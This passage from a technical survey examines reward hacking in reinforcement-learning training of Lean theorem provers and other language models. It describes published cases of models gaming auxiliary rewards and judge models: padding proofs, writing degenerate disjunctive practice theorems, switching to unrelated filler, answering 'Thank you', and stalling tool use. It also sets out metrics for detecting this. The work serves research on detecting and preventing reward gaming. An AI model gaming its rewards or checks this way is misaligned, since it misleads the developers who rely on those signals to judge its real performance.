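Pooling attempts at different theorems gives a misleading correlation between A and success. Suppose a prover makes eight attempts at an easy theorem and proves it six times, with an A of 0.9 in half the attempts and 0.7 in the other half. It makes eight attempts at a hard theorem and proves it twice, with an A of 0.4 in half and 0.2 in the other half. If each theorem's successes are split evenly between its higher-scoring and lower-scoring attempts, A does not predict which attempt at a given theorem will succeed. Yet the pooled correlation is 0.46, because the easy theorem has both higher A and more successes.

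Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran into the same trap. In their pooled data, answers that met more grading criteria seemed to contain no more false claims, or even fewer, because hard questions produced both low scores and many errors. They subtracted each question's average from its values at the different checkpoints, and a positive relationship appeared. GRPO makes a similar correction easy for a prover, because it already samples several attempts at each theorem. The developer subtracts the group's mean from A and from V, then computes the correlation over all the groups:

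correlation = Σ(A − group mean)(V − group mean) / √(Σ(A − group mean)² · Σ(V − group mean)²)

For a single theorem, the correlation equals √(p(1 − p)) · (A_success − A_failure) / std(A), so it is a standardized form of the difference between the success and failure averages. If all theorems in the illustration are equally hard, and A has a standard deviation of 0.15 within both the successes and the failures, the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.57.

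A correlation of 0.57 would look healthy to anyone who had not seen the earlier value, although nearly all the extra credit went to failures. Pan and colleagues similarly found that the correlation between proxy and true reward was lower for trained agents than for early checkpoints, but was still high while the agents were hacking the proxy. It was negative in only one of the four simulated environments they tested. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy by its positive correlation with the true reward under the base policy, and they describe hacking as the breakdown of that correlation under optimization. Hacking can therefore occur while the correlation is still positive. The correlation can also fall without hacking, because a prover that learns to get most of the way through every proof narrows the difference between its successes and failures.

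If the auxiliary credit is all-or-nothing, an odds ratio serves the same purpose. Wang and colleagues divided the odds that a successful answer contained the rewarded shortcut by the odds that an unsuccessful one did, using the first 60 training steps, before any hacking had begun. Across six runs, hacking tended to start sooner when this ratio was higher. It started around step 478 with a ratio of 0.53 and around step 68 with a ratio of 1.02. They attribute this to training reinforcing a shortcut when it happens to accompany success. Six runs are few, but the result suggests that padding is more dangerous when it is common in accepted proofs.

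### Theorems with no successes

If every attempt at a theorem fails, V does not vary and the correlation cannot be computed. The developer should exclude such theorems and report how many there were, because counting them as zeros would lower the correlation whenever the batch got harder. But A has the most influence on these theorems, so a developer who excludes them without examining them separately would overlook the place where gaming is most likely.

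More attempts sometimes solve the problem. A prover that succeeds once in a hundred tries has an 8% chance of at least one success in 8 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. Making 256 attempts per theorem takes too much compute to do at every step, but it is feasible for a few dozen theorems at a few checkpoints.

For theorems that still have no success, the developer can test whether the credited steps help another prover finish the proof. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system that does this for a different purpose. When Lean rejects a proof, the system keeps the steps before the error if Lean confirms them, then tries to complete the proof from there. With one language model, the search proved 37 theorems that plain sampling had missed, 16 of them by completing such a partial proof. With another model, it proved 53 that plain sampling had missed, 23 of them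 from a partial proof.

To measure this, the developer would take the valid beginnings of failed attempts from an early and a late checkpoint and give them to one fixed prover, with the same number of tries for each. The fixed prover would also attempt the bare theorems. If the late beginnings receive more credit but lead to no more finished proofs, the extra credit does not reflect progress toward a proof. For example, a beginning that only restates ten facts leaves the prover about where it started. The test is close to Kim and Yun's interpretation of their tactic rewards as an approximation to the probability that a partial proof can be completed. The test can't measure progress on theorems that the fixed prover never finishes from any starting point.

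### The exploitation rate

All the measures so far treat A as a number. Mahmoud and colleagues look instead at the individual credits that make up the reward. In their experiments, a judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that it marks as satisfied. They ask what fraction of the credits won since the last checkpoint a stricter panel would reject:

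exploitation rate = Σ u·N·J / Σ u·N

The sum runs over all criteria for all test questions, and u is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three members of the panel reject it now, and 0 otherwise. If a model gains ten new credits of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. A credit that only two of the three members reject does not count as rejected, so the rate is a lower bound on the share of new credits that are wrong, to the extent that the panel is right.

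They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO in four runs, using medical or science questions and a weak or strong training judge. Every 25 iterations, they graded the model's answers to the same 300 test questions per subject. The panel consisted of three frontier models from different companies. On individual criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science, while the strong judge agreed 92% of the time in both.

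| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward rose steeply, while the panel's reward improved much less and levelled off. The computing budget allowed only one run of each kind, but two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak judge showed the same pattern, starting near 39% and climbing by about 25 points.

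The trend in the rate is better evidence of divergence than its level, because a model's answers vary between samples. Even an unchanged model would receive some "new" credits at each checkpoint, and some of those would be judging errors. This background may account for most of the flat rates under the strong judge. A developer could estimate it by sampling the starting model twice and computing the rate between the two samples.

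Counting only new credits makes the measure sensitive to recent changes. *Rubric Dropout* tracks the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects, whether the credits are old or new. If a model has 900 old credits, of which 10% are wrong, and wins 100 new ones, of which 60% are wrong, the share of wrong credits among all of them rises only from 10% to 15%. The cost of the exploitation rate is the extra grading, since three expensive models must grade every test answer at every checkpoint. (Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal based on the model's own probabilities.)

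### From grading criteria to proof steps

A prover developer can use the kernel in place of the panel when credit is for a whole proof, as with a learned judge that predicts whether Lean will accept it. If the judge newly accepts a proof that Lean rejects, that credit is wrong.

This measure does not work for credit given to steps. When a panel rejects a criterion, it marks the credit as a mistake. When the kernel rejects a proof, the tactics before the error may all be sound. Some are also useful, since Acharya and colleagues completed proofs from rejected attempts. If every credit in a failed proof counted as exploitation, a prover with a 20% pass rate and equal credit in every attempt would score 80% for exploitation even if it never exploited the reward.

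So the stricter check has to examine the step itself. Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, faced a similar problem when they trained a model to rewrite Lean proofs in a more modular way. Their score counts the separate subgoals that a proof introduces, which a model could inflate with worthless ones, so they count only subgoals that pass several rules against trivial and duplicate cases. They say that the rules reduce such artifacts without removing every debatable case. On this model, a developer could reject the credit for a subgoal if it

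- repeats a subgoal that the attempt has already proved,
- restates the goal it is supposed to simplify,
- follows from a single automatic tactic, or
- establishes a fact that the finished proof never uses.

The third rule needs care because an easy subgoal can still be necessary. The last rule applies only to accepted proofs. In a failed attempt, a fact may be unused because the attempt ended before the step that would have used it, so a better check is whether a fixed prover finishes more often with the fact than without it.

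The developer also has to decide what counts as a new credit, because a prover may write a completely different proof at each checkpoint, while a grading criterion stays the same. If the reward is for a fixed list of lemmas, the formula carries over directly, with a lemma in place of a criterion. Otherwise, the developer can treat a credit as new if no sampled attempt at that theorem earned credit for the same subgoal at the previous checkpoint. This requires the same number of attempts at each checkpoint, because a larger sample would turn up more subgoals. The developer also has to match subgoals by their statements after standardizing variable names, or a prover could earn the same credit again by renaming a variable.

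## What do published prover training runs show?

These measures are hard to apply to published runs because few developers release both an auxiliary curve and a verified one. Those who have released something comparable rewarded their models for different things: valid tactics, good decompositions, the style of accepted proofs, and useful practice theorems. None of their curves shows the auxiliary reward rising while verified success falls, but in several of these runs gaming would have been hard to detect.

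### Credit for valid tactics

Kim and Yun published the most direct pair of curves. They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 theorems with four attempts per theorem. Their outcome reward depends on whether Lean accepts the whole proof. Their tactic reward, described earlier, gives 1 to every tactic in an accepted proof. In a rejected proof, it gives −0.05 to each tactic before the first error and −0.1 to each tactic from the error onwards.

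Tactics after the error build on an invalid step, so they get the lower score even when Lean reports no error in them. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. The update subtracts the group's pass rate from each score and applies the result only to the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If half the attempts in a group pass, a tactic in an accepted proof gets +0.5. In a rejected proof, a tactic before the error gets −0.55 and one after it gets −0.6.

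The paper compares three reward schemes: outcome only, tactic only, and both combined. With outcome reward only, the outcome curve rose gradually and levelled off at a relatively low value. With tactic reward only, the tactic curve levelled off early. With both, the two curves rose together and the outcome reward ended higher. Average proof length stayed stable, and entropy (how varied the model's choices are) ended lowest in the combined run.

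The two curves could hardly have diverged. Suppose a prover passes half its attempts, and the tactic curve averages the scores within each attempt. If the prover learned to delay the first error in every failed proof from the start to the end, without finishing any more proofs, the mean tactic reward would rise by at most 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. A gain of just over two percentage points in the pass rate would raise it by the same amount. Kim and Yun also smoothed their curves heavily, with a factor of 0.99, so a difference that small would not be visible.

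Gaming this reward gains the prover little, because delaying an error improves a tactic's score by 0.05, while finishing the proof improves it by more than 1. The run is therefore some evidence that a small, always negative score for failed proofs is safe, but little evidence about whether it is safe to give a positive reward for partial progress.

The scheme does have one loophole, because a proof that exceeds the 15-second limit counts as a failure but its tactics score 0 instead of −0.05 or −0.1. A prover could therefore raise its tactic reward slightly by timing out instead of failing with an error. The length curve would not show this, since a slow tactic can be very short. The share of attempts that time out would show it, but it is not one of the four quantities plotted.

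For the final checkpoints, Kim and Yun report pass@k, the share of theorems proved at least once in k attempts. They used the test half of miniF2F, which has 244 problems, and the test part of ProofNet, which has 186 theorems from undergraduate textbooks. These are the results for STP-Lean, in percent with standard deviations:

| Training | miniF2F pass@64 | ProofNet pass@32 | ProofNet pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
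| None (starting model) | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| Outcome reward only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic reward only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 18.3 ± 0 | 17.9 ± 0.8 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7 ± 0.6 | 17.6 ± 0.6 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |

The combined reward beats the outcome reward by 1.3 points on miniF2F, or about three problems, and ties with it on ProofNet at 64 attempts. With DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the advantage at 64 attempts is 0.4 points on miniF2F (57.8 ± 0.4 against 57.4 ± 0.4) and 0.9 on ProofNet (18.5 ± 0.3 against 17.6 ± 0.8). These differences are small, and the results are noisy. The tactic-only row has a lower ProofNet score with 64 attempts than with 32, which must be noise because extra attempts cannot lower the chance of at least one success. If the standard deviations come from repeated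 sampling of one checkpoint, as is usual, they leave out the variation between training runs.

In the run in the last row of the table, every tactic in a failed proof gets −0.1, so the tactic reward only repeats Lean's verdict at each tactic and contains no information about partial progress. This run still scored 58.7% on miniF2F, within the noise of the full scheme's score, and at 32 attempts it did slightly better (57.7 ± 0.2 against 57.1 ± 0.8). Most of the miniF2F gain therefore seems to come from applying the verdict a second time, at the tokens that choose the tactics. On ProofNet the full scheme was about one point better, a difference of two theorems.

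Kim and Yun also print a failed proof of a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem about a function on the integers. Their trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results, and then called an arithmetic tactic that cannot handle the goal. Every substitution was valid, but Kim and Yun judge the approach unproductive. The proof looks much like padding, but one example cannot show whether training made such steps more common. Showing that would require counting them at an early and a late checkpoint.

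### A score that predicts success

In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, the reinforcement learning reward does not depend on whether the prover ever finishes the theorem. The prover proposes lemmas L₁, …, L_k for a theorem G and earns

S = v · r

Here v is a validity gate. It is 1 if Lean accepts a proof of G from the lemmas and random testing finds no counterexample to any lemma, and 0 otherwise. Without the testing, the prover could propose a false lemma, from which anything follows. The other factor, r, measures how much simpler the lemmas are than the theorem:

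r = max(1 − d̄/d(G), 0), where d̄ = T · log Σ exp(d(L_i)/T)

The function d counts the logical and program operators in a statement. The quantity d̄ is a smoothed maximum of the lemmas' counts, slightly above the largest, and T controls the smoothing. In the paper's example, a theorem with 18 operators splits into lemmas with 7 and 8. If we set T = 1 for illustration, d̄ is 8.3 and r is 0.54.

The score predicts success well on Verina, a benchmark of 189 program-verification tasks. Its AUROC there is 0.903, which means that if one picks a proved task and an unproved task at random, the proved one has the better score about 90% of the time. (The calculation uses a raw version of the score, in which lower is better.)

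However, the AUROC of 0.903 compares different tasks. Easy tasks tend to have simple lemmas and be provable, so part of the AUROC may reflect task difficulty, like the pooled correlation in the previous section. GRPO compares eight decompositions of the same theorem, and the AUROC is not direct evidence that the score ranks those correctly.

Even a score that ranks them well at first can stop doing so, because training changes which decompositions the prover writes. In this invented example, a prover writes three kinds of decomposition for one theorem:

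| Decomposition | S | Chance of a finished proof | Share at the start | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several long, clumsy lemmas | 0.2 | 10% | 49% | 0% |
| Lemmas that each isolate one property | 0.5 | 60% | 49% | 10% |
| One short lemma, nearly as hard as the theorem | 0.7 | 5% | 2% | 90% |

At the start, the mean score is 0.36, 34% of attempts end in a finished proof, and the AUROC is 0.75. Later, the mean score is 0.68, only 11% of attempts succeed, and the AUROC is 0.24, which is worse than guessing. The scoring rule and the chance of success for each kind of decomposition stay the same throughout. The short, hard lemma was too rare at the start to affect the AUROC. It also passes the validity gate, because it is true and implies the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a very short statement, so it would be rated as simple by an operator count.

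The published results show no sign of such a reversal. During training, the mean raw score fell from 282 to 185 on Verina and by about a quarter on two other benchmarks, so the lemmas became simpler. Verified success also rose. On Verina, reinforcement learning raised the supervised model's success rate by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points, or two to six tasks, depending on the number of parallel runs allowed per task. The rate rose from 26.9% to 29.1% with one run and from 66.1% to 68.8% with 32. These gains come from a single training run, which the paper acknowledges is too little to establish statistical significance.

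But the paper does not plot the score and the success rate against training steps, so a reader cannot tell whether success stopped improving before the score did. The two changes may also cover different periods, because the paper gives the raw scores only as "before" and "after" training, which could include the supervised stage.

An experiment that paired different models provides better evidence against gaming. Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, completed 54.4% of the Verina tasks when GPT-5.2-Pro supplied the lemmas and 58.2% when the trained prover did. The trained prover's lemmas helped a model that had not been trained alongside it, which is close to the fixed-prover test described earlier. But supervised training might account for the whole advantage, since the experiment did not include lemmas the prover generated before reinforcement learning.

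The developers also report a problem that could produce a divergence without the prover gaming the reward. When they combined the rewards for decomposing theorems and for completing proofs in one objective, the gradients from decomposition dominated and the prover stopped getting better at completing proofs. They give no curves for this, but the mechanism is plausible. The decomposition score is continuous, so attempts in almost every group score differently and give the prover something to learn from. In many groups of proof attempts, every attempt fails and the group contributes nothing. Most of each update therefore goes toward real improvement in decomposition rather than in completing proofs.

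One published run used reinforcement learning only for decomposition and maintained proof completion through supervised training on successful proofs. This stops one reward from crowding out the other, but it also means that a decomposition that scores well without leading to a proof no longer loses reward when the proof fails.

The score also suits programs much better than mathematics. When the developers computed r for human-written decompositions, it was positive for 9 of 14 theorems about program correctness and zero for all 10 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. A prover trained on this score would therefore score zero for decomposing those 10 theorems the way people did.

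Dong, Mahankali and Ma (2024), in *Formal Theorem Proving by Rewarding LLMs to Decompose Proofs Hierarchically*, also used reinforcement learning to teach a prover to split theorems into lemmas, without giving it the relevant lemmas at test time. Rewarding proved lemmas is sounder than counting operators because the kernel checks each lemma. It could still go wrong if the prover can earn the reward by proving easy lemmas that the theorem does not need.

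### Extra reward for accepted proofs only

Ji and colleagues plotted training reward beside a test score for a prover based on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and both rose. This is limited evidence that auxiliary reward tracks verified success, because the only auxiliary reward was a small one for correct format, which the model already followed before reinforcement learning began. The reward curve therefore depended almost entirely on whether Lean accepted the proofs, and had little room to diverge from verified success. The test theorems were also a sample of the training data.

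On other theorems, the same prover improved much less. These are the pass@128 results, in percent:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (test half) | 76.2 | 78.2 |
| ProofNet (test part) | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| ProverBench (325 competition and textbook problems) | 50.8 | 48.7 |

Even the gain on miniF2F depends on whether revised proofs count. Ji and colleagues trained the prover to read Lean's error messages and revise its proof, and its scores after training include one revision. Counting only the first proof in each attempt, the trained prover solved 75.4% of miniF2F at 32 attempts, compared with 75.6% for the original model. It seems to have learned to correct proofs more than to write them. Reward and test scores can therefore both rise with little progress on new theorems, even when there is almost no auxiliary reward to exploit.

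In a separate experiment with a different base model, they tried three further rewards, for the number of tactics, the use of powerful automatic tactics, and the closing of goals. They paid these only for accepted proofs:

- reward for a rejected proof = R_failed
- reward for an accepted proof = R_success + λA

Under this rule, padding a failed proof adds no reward. If the auxiliary reward rises, the prover is either finishing more proofs or getting more reward per finished proof.

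The second possibility can still do harm. Suppose three of four attempts pass and score 1, the fourth fails and scores 0, and the goal-closing bonus adds 1 to two of the accepted proofs and 0 to the third. The rewards are 2, 2, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1.25. The third accepted proof falls below the mean, so its advantage is −0.30 and the update makes a correct proof less likely. The tactic count carries a greater risk because it has no upper limit. If the code matched the printed formula, with the reported weight of 1, a twenty-tactic proof would receive 20 for its length and 1 for being correct.

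With the success-or-failure reward alone, the prover solved 68.4% of miniF2F at 32 attempts. Adding the tactic-count bonus gave 69.2%, the automation bonus 68.0% and the goal-closing bonus 67.2%, all within three problems of the first score. Ji and colleagues report only these final scores for the experiment. Without curves for length and bonus credit per accepted proof, a reader cannot tell whether the prover changed its style to earn the bonus.

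They saw training collapse in another run, but not because of the reward. They had averaged the loss within each attempt before averaging across attempts, as GRPO does, and concluded that this gave tokens in long attempts too little weight.

### A reward for writing practice theorems

The best-documented gaming in prover training involves a model that writes theorems for the prover to practise on. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used copies of a 7-billion-parameter prover as a solver, a writer and a guide. In each round, the solver makes eight attempts at each of 3,323 target theorems. For every target still unsolved, the writer produces a related but easier theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. The guide scores the new theorems for quality.

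The solver receives reward only for proofs that Lean accepts, apart from a penalty for very long attempts. The writer's reward is R_solve × R_guide. R_solve is 0 if all the solver's attempts at a new theorem fail or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, it is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. R_solve is highest for a theorem that the solver proves once in eight tries. R_guide is higher for theorems that are relevant to the target and simply stated.

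Bailey and colleagues then removed the guide, so the writer's only reward was R_solve. After the solver had made about 4 million attempts, the writer began to produce many more theorems of usable difficulty, but they were degenerate. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such theorems are an easy way for the writer to reach the right difficulty, because the solver needs to prove only one clause but has to find one it can prove.

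The extra practice did not help. Without the guide, the solver had proved fewer targets at every point in training. Bailey and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate the share of targets that each system would eventually solve, and got 65.5% without the guide and 67.1% with it. These fitted limits are weak evidence by themselves, and the consistent gap during training is more convincing. Refitting the main run on random halves of its data gave limits with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the other fit is equally uncertain, the 1.6-point difference between the two limits is about one standard deviation from zero.

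The loss from this gaming is visible only on the fixed set of targets. It would not show up in a pass rate calculated over everything the solver attempts, because Lean checked the proofs of the degenerate theorems like any others, and the accepted ones were valid.

Without the guide, the system still solved more targets than ordinary reinforcement learning did, and more than a system whose writer received no training. The worst version had neither a guide nor the unsolved targets in the writer's prompt. Its writer produced many suitably difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

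Bailey and colleagues plot the writer's reward over time only for the full system, where it rose while the guide's score stayed high. For the system without a guide, readers have to use the number of usable theorems as a proxy for the reward. The main measure of success is cumulative, so a target still counts as solved even if the solver can no longer prove it, and the curve cannot fall. They also plot the current pass@8 on the targets, which can fall, but only for the full system, where it rose steadily.

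### No published run with a falling pass rate

No published prover run from 2026 appears to show an auxiliary reward rising while verified success falls. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the schemes above give failed proofs very little credit or none, and developers have little reason to publish a run that made their prover worse.

In the closest case, from Milikic and colleagues, a learned judge accepted more invalid proofs as training went on. Its accuracy fell from 87.9% at step 25 to 81.9% at step 125, then stayed almost flat to step 250. By step 250, a weaker judge that reads the proof and outputs a single true-or-false token was accepting 74.1% of invalid proofs. Milikic and colleagues describe the results for the weaker judges as consistent with reward hacking. A high rate of false acceptance means that invalid proofs earned reward, but valid proofs did not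 necessarily become rarer.

Verified proofs did not become rarer with the best judge. At the end of training, the prover solved 62.2% ± 0.8 of miniF2F problems with one attempt at each, compared with 62.4% ± 0.6 for a prover trained on Lean's verdicts alone. A second run with the judge reached 62.7%.

Verified success fell on one measure, pass@32, but mainly in the runs without a judge. Pass@32 dropped from 72.8% to 71.3% with Lean's verdicts alone, and to 69.7% when Lean had only 13 seconds per proof instead of 60. With the judge it was 72.4%, a change no larger than the noise. Milikic and colleagues think GRPO was concentrating the prover on proofs it could already find. A developer who saw pass@32 fall in a run with an auxiliary reward would need a comparison run without that reward to tell whether it caused the drop.

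## What does gaming look like when both rewards are recorded?

The clear examples of gaming come from outside formal proof, in runs where language models played a text game, solved competition mathematics problems in ordinary language, edited film trailers or explained access-control decisions. The researchers recorded both the auxiliary reward and a more trusted measure of success.

The most important detail in a comparison with provers is whether the training objective kept the outcome reward, which is given for success at the whole task. Prover training usually keeps it. Runs without it show how an auxiliary reward fails on its own, and runs with it show how much the outcome reward counteracts that failure.

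### Runs trained on the auxiliary reward alone

ALFWorld is a text game in which the player does household chores, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, by typing up to 30 commands. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play it, using rewards from a process reward model, a second network that scores each command. Choudhury had trained that network on 10,000 recorded games to predict the final result from the situation and the command, so its scores were direct estimates of the outcome reward.

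The player's success rate rose to 82%, then started falling after 400 training steps and dropped to 70%, while the process reward kept rising. The two curves have the same shape as Gao and colleagues' proxy and gold scores, but here the gold reward was actual task success or failure.

Choudhury also looked for a warning sign that would not require measuring success. One candidate was an ensemble of process reward models, each trained on a different part of the data. If the player were exploiting the quirks of one model, the others might score it lower. But all their scores rose, so the ensemble gave no warning.

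Retraining the reward model on fresh games worked better. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8%, then 88.1%. Progress levelled off within each round and resumed after retraining, which fits Gao and colleagues' calculation about fresh labels. However, some of the gain may come from more training.

In mathematics, the fall was much steeper. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 problems with known answers. A larger model acted as judge. It read each solution next to a reference solution and scored the reasoning 0, 0.5 or 1. In one run, the judge's score was the only reward, and accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of 674 competition problems, went through three phases:

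- Over the first 300 steps, accuracy rose to 44.0%.
- From step 300, solutions became much longer and accuracy stopped improving.
- After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the judge's average score climbed to its maximum of 1.

Length gave about 300 steps of warning. By the end, the model had learned to switch to an unrelated exercise when it could not solve a problem. Tan and colleagues asked the step-1,000 model which integers n make n² + 1 a divisor of n! + 1. All three sampled solutions began with real work, but after 1,500 to 2,000 tokens each switched to the same exercise about perpendicular vectors, solved it correctly and gave its answer. Tan and colleagues think the judge scored this filler highly because every step in it was sound.

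The same model still solved an easier number theory problem in all three attempts, and on two other easy problems it did about as well as models trained in the ordinary way. The sample is very small, but it suggests the collapse could go undetected on a test set of easy problems.

The judge was quite accurate by ordinary standards, agreeing with the majority of three human annotators on 91.2% of 500 solutions from the base model. Agreement was 94.6% on the 332 solutions with correct answers, which implies about 85% on the 168 with wrong answers. But these solutions came from a model that had not yet been rewarded for writing about perpendicular vectors. Agreement with people at the start of training is therefore weak evidence that a judge will remain reliable.

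### Adding up step scores

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces some of this gaming to how developers combine the scores of individual steps. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. If a solution's steps score 0.8, 0.7 and −0.6, the total is 0.9. Adding three harmless steps at 0.5 each would raise the total to 2.4 without correcting the mistake.

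Cheng and colleagues instead credited the steps with the score of the worst one, which is −0.6 with or without the additions. Steps after the worst one get no credit. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics with a process reward model to compare the two methods.

When the rewards were summed, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. Summing let the model gain reward by writing high-scoring plans for a solution without carrying them out.

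With the worst-step score, gaming started much later. In a run that used only the process reward, verified correctness dropped sharply at training step 270 while the process reward rose. The model had begun to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model scores a solution step by step, without information about whether more steps will follow, so it gave these remarks high scores.

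Over the first 250 steps, a developer would have had good reason to trust the auxiliary reward. The best checkpoint from the process-only run averaged 49.3 on the benchmarks, compared with 48.3 for a run trained only on checked answers.

An auxiliary reward that adds up a prover's valid tactics favours padding. One that depends on the worst tactic favours short attempts that avoid any risk, because an attempt with a single safe tactic has no bad step.

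Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose a score that makes padding slightly costly. They train a network to estimate h(t), the probability that step t is the first mistake, given that all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

r_t = log(1 − h(t))

These rewards are never positive, and their sum is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is correct. If three steps carry risks of 10%, 10% and 20%, that probability is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648. Adding ten filler steps with a 1% risk each would lower it to 0.586.

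When Zhang and colleagues trained on earlier kinds of process reward, they saw rewards rise while accuracy fell. They report that their own process reward was more robust and worked about as well as training on checked answers. But its formula alone does not prevent a model from answering "Thank you", because the network also has to learn that stopping without a solution is a mistake.

A process reward model trained with human step labels can be easier to game than one trained without them. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on solutions that people had labeled step by step, and another on the same solutions without the labels. When used as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model trained with labels was prone to rapid gaming. The model trained without them also failed at times, but less often and less severely.

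### Runs that kept the outcome reward

Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with both rewards, but they supplied correct answers for only about 800 of their 8,000 problems. With worst-step scoring, this small amount of outcome reward kept training stable and gave their best average score, 53.3. With summing, the run still collapsed at step 25, like the run without outcome reward.

They then doubled the process reward in a run with worst-step scoring, and it collapsed at step 365. The two rewards and accuracy fell together, so this was not a divergence. The collapse began four steps earlier, when long, repetitive solutions first appeared among those the answer checker marked correct. Training reinforced the repetition, and the model broke down within five updates.

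A plot of the gap between the rewards would have given no warning of this collapse, but the share of solutions cut off at the length limit and a repetition score both changed just before it. The repetition score takes every pair of positions in a text and measures how long the passages that follow them stay identical. Among correct solutions, the share cut off and the share with high repetition scores were both zero before step 361.

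Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to repetitive solutions. The model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the score does not detect, and training still collapsed. They attribute the collapse to wrongly accepted solutions, so the run is as much evidence of a flaw in the outcome reward as in the auxiliary one.

The clearest divergence with an outcome reward comes from film editing. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit trailers by calling tools over many turns. The outcome reward scored the finished edit. A judge model also scored every turn, and the update used

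advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage

Here the outcome advantage compares the finished edit with the finished edits from other attempts at the same task. The process advantage compares the turn with the same turn in those attempts.

After update 30 of 50, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward declined. The model was inspecting more footage and reasoning at greater length, which the judge liked, but it often ran out of its budget before delivering anything. These are the results on held-out films:

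| | Untrained | Outcome reward only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 |
| Choosing shots | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 |
| Fine editing | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 |
| Attempts cut off by the budget | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% |
| Tool calls per attempt | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 |

The drop in the shot-selection score is the most convincing evidence of harm, because a program computes that score by comparing the chosen shots with those in the real trailer. The model ended up well below its untrained level. Choosing every available shot would have scored 0.478, almost the same as the trained model.

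The process reward helped only on fine editing. That task's score comes entirely from a judge model. A different model scored the turns, but both belong to Google's Gemini family, so some of the gain could reflect similarities in how the two models score.

In another run, Zhao and colleagues reduced the process weight to zero between updates 20 and 30, and the average score reached 0.447. This suggests that continuing the process reward caused the decline.

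### When the outcome reward gives protection

Tan and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They kept the outcome reward in every run and changed only what they added to it. Some of the additions were deliberately uninformative, such as a reward for length or a random score. The accuracy figures are for OlympiadBench, in percent:

| Extra reward | Paid for | Peak | Step 1,090 |
|---|---|---|---|
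| None | – | 45.0 | 43.0 |
| Judge's score | Correct answers only | 50.0 | 49.7 |
| Length | Correct answers only | 47.0 | 40.5 |
| Random score (0, 0.5 or 1) | Correct answers only | 42.4 | 37.4 |
| Length | All answers | 43.1 | 1.7 |

The last run lost almost all its accuracy even though its outcome reward was correct throughout. It differed from the other length run only in that wrong answers could also earn the extra reward. These appear to be single runs, but a fall from 43.1% to 1.7% is far too large to be ordinary variation.

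The arithmetic of the advantages shows how this can happen. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Seven answers, including both correct ones, have 1,000 tokens, and one wrong answer has 8,000. Tan and colleagues normalize each reward separately and add the results:

| Answer | From correctness | From length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +1.73 | −0.38 | +1.35 |
| Wrong, short | −0.58 | −0.38 | −0.96 |
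| Wrong, long | −0.58 | +2.65 | +2.07 |

The update reinforces the long wrong answer more than the correct ones. If the developer had instead computed V + 0.1A, with length as a fraction of 8,000 tokens, and normalized the sum once, the long wrong answer's advantage would have been −0.41 and the correct ones' +1.73.

Including an outcome reward in the objective therefore doesn't guarantee a safe run. It protects well when the design keeps a failed attempt from outscoring a successful one. A small weight on the auxiliary reward does this only in groups that contain a success, and even there it can fail if the developer normalizes the two rewards separately, as Zhao and colleagues did.

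Giving the extra reward only to successful attempts, as Ji and colleagues did with accepted proofs, removes the strongest incentive to game it. Tan and colleagues also tried multiplying the judge's score by the outcome reward, so a wrong answer earned nothing. This avoided the collapse, and accuracy peaked at 46.7%, close to the 46.3% of a run with only the outcome reward. Some extra rewards still do harm under such a restriction. In the table, length and random scores both left the model less accurate than no extra reward.

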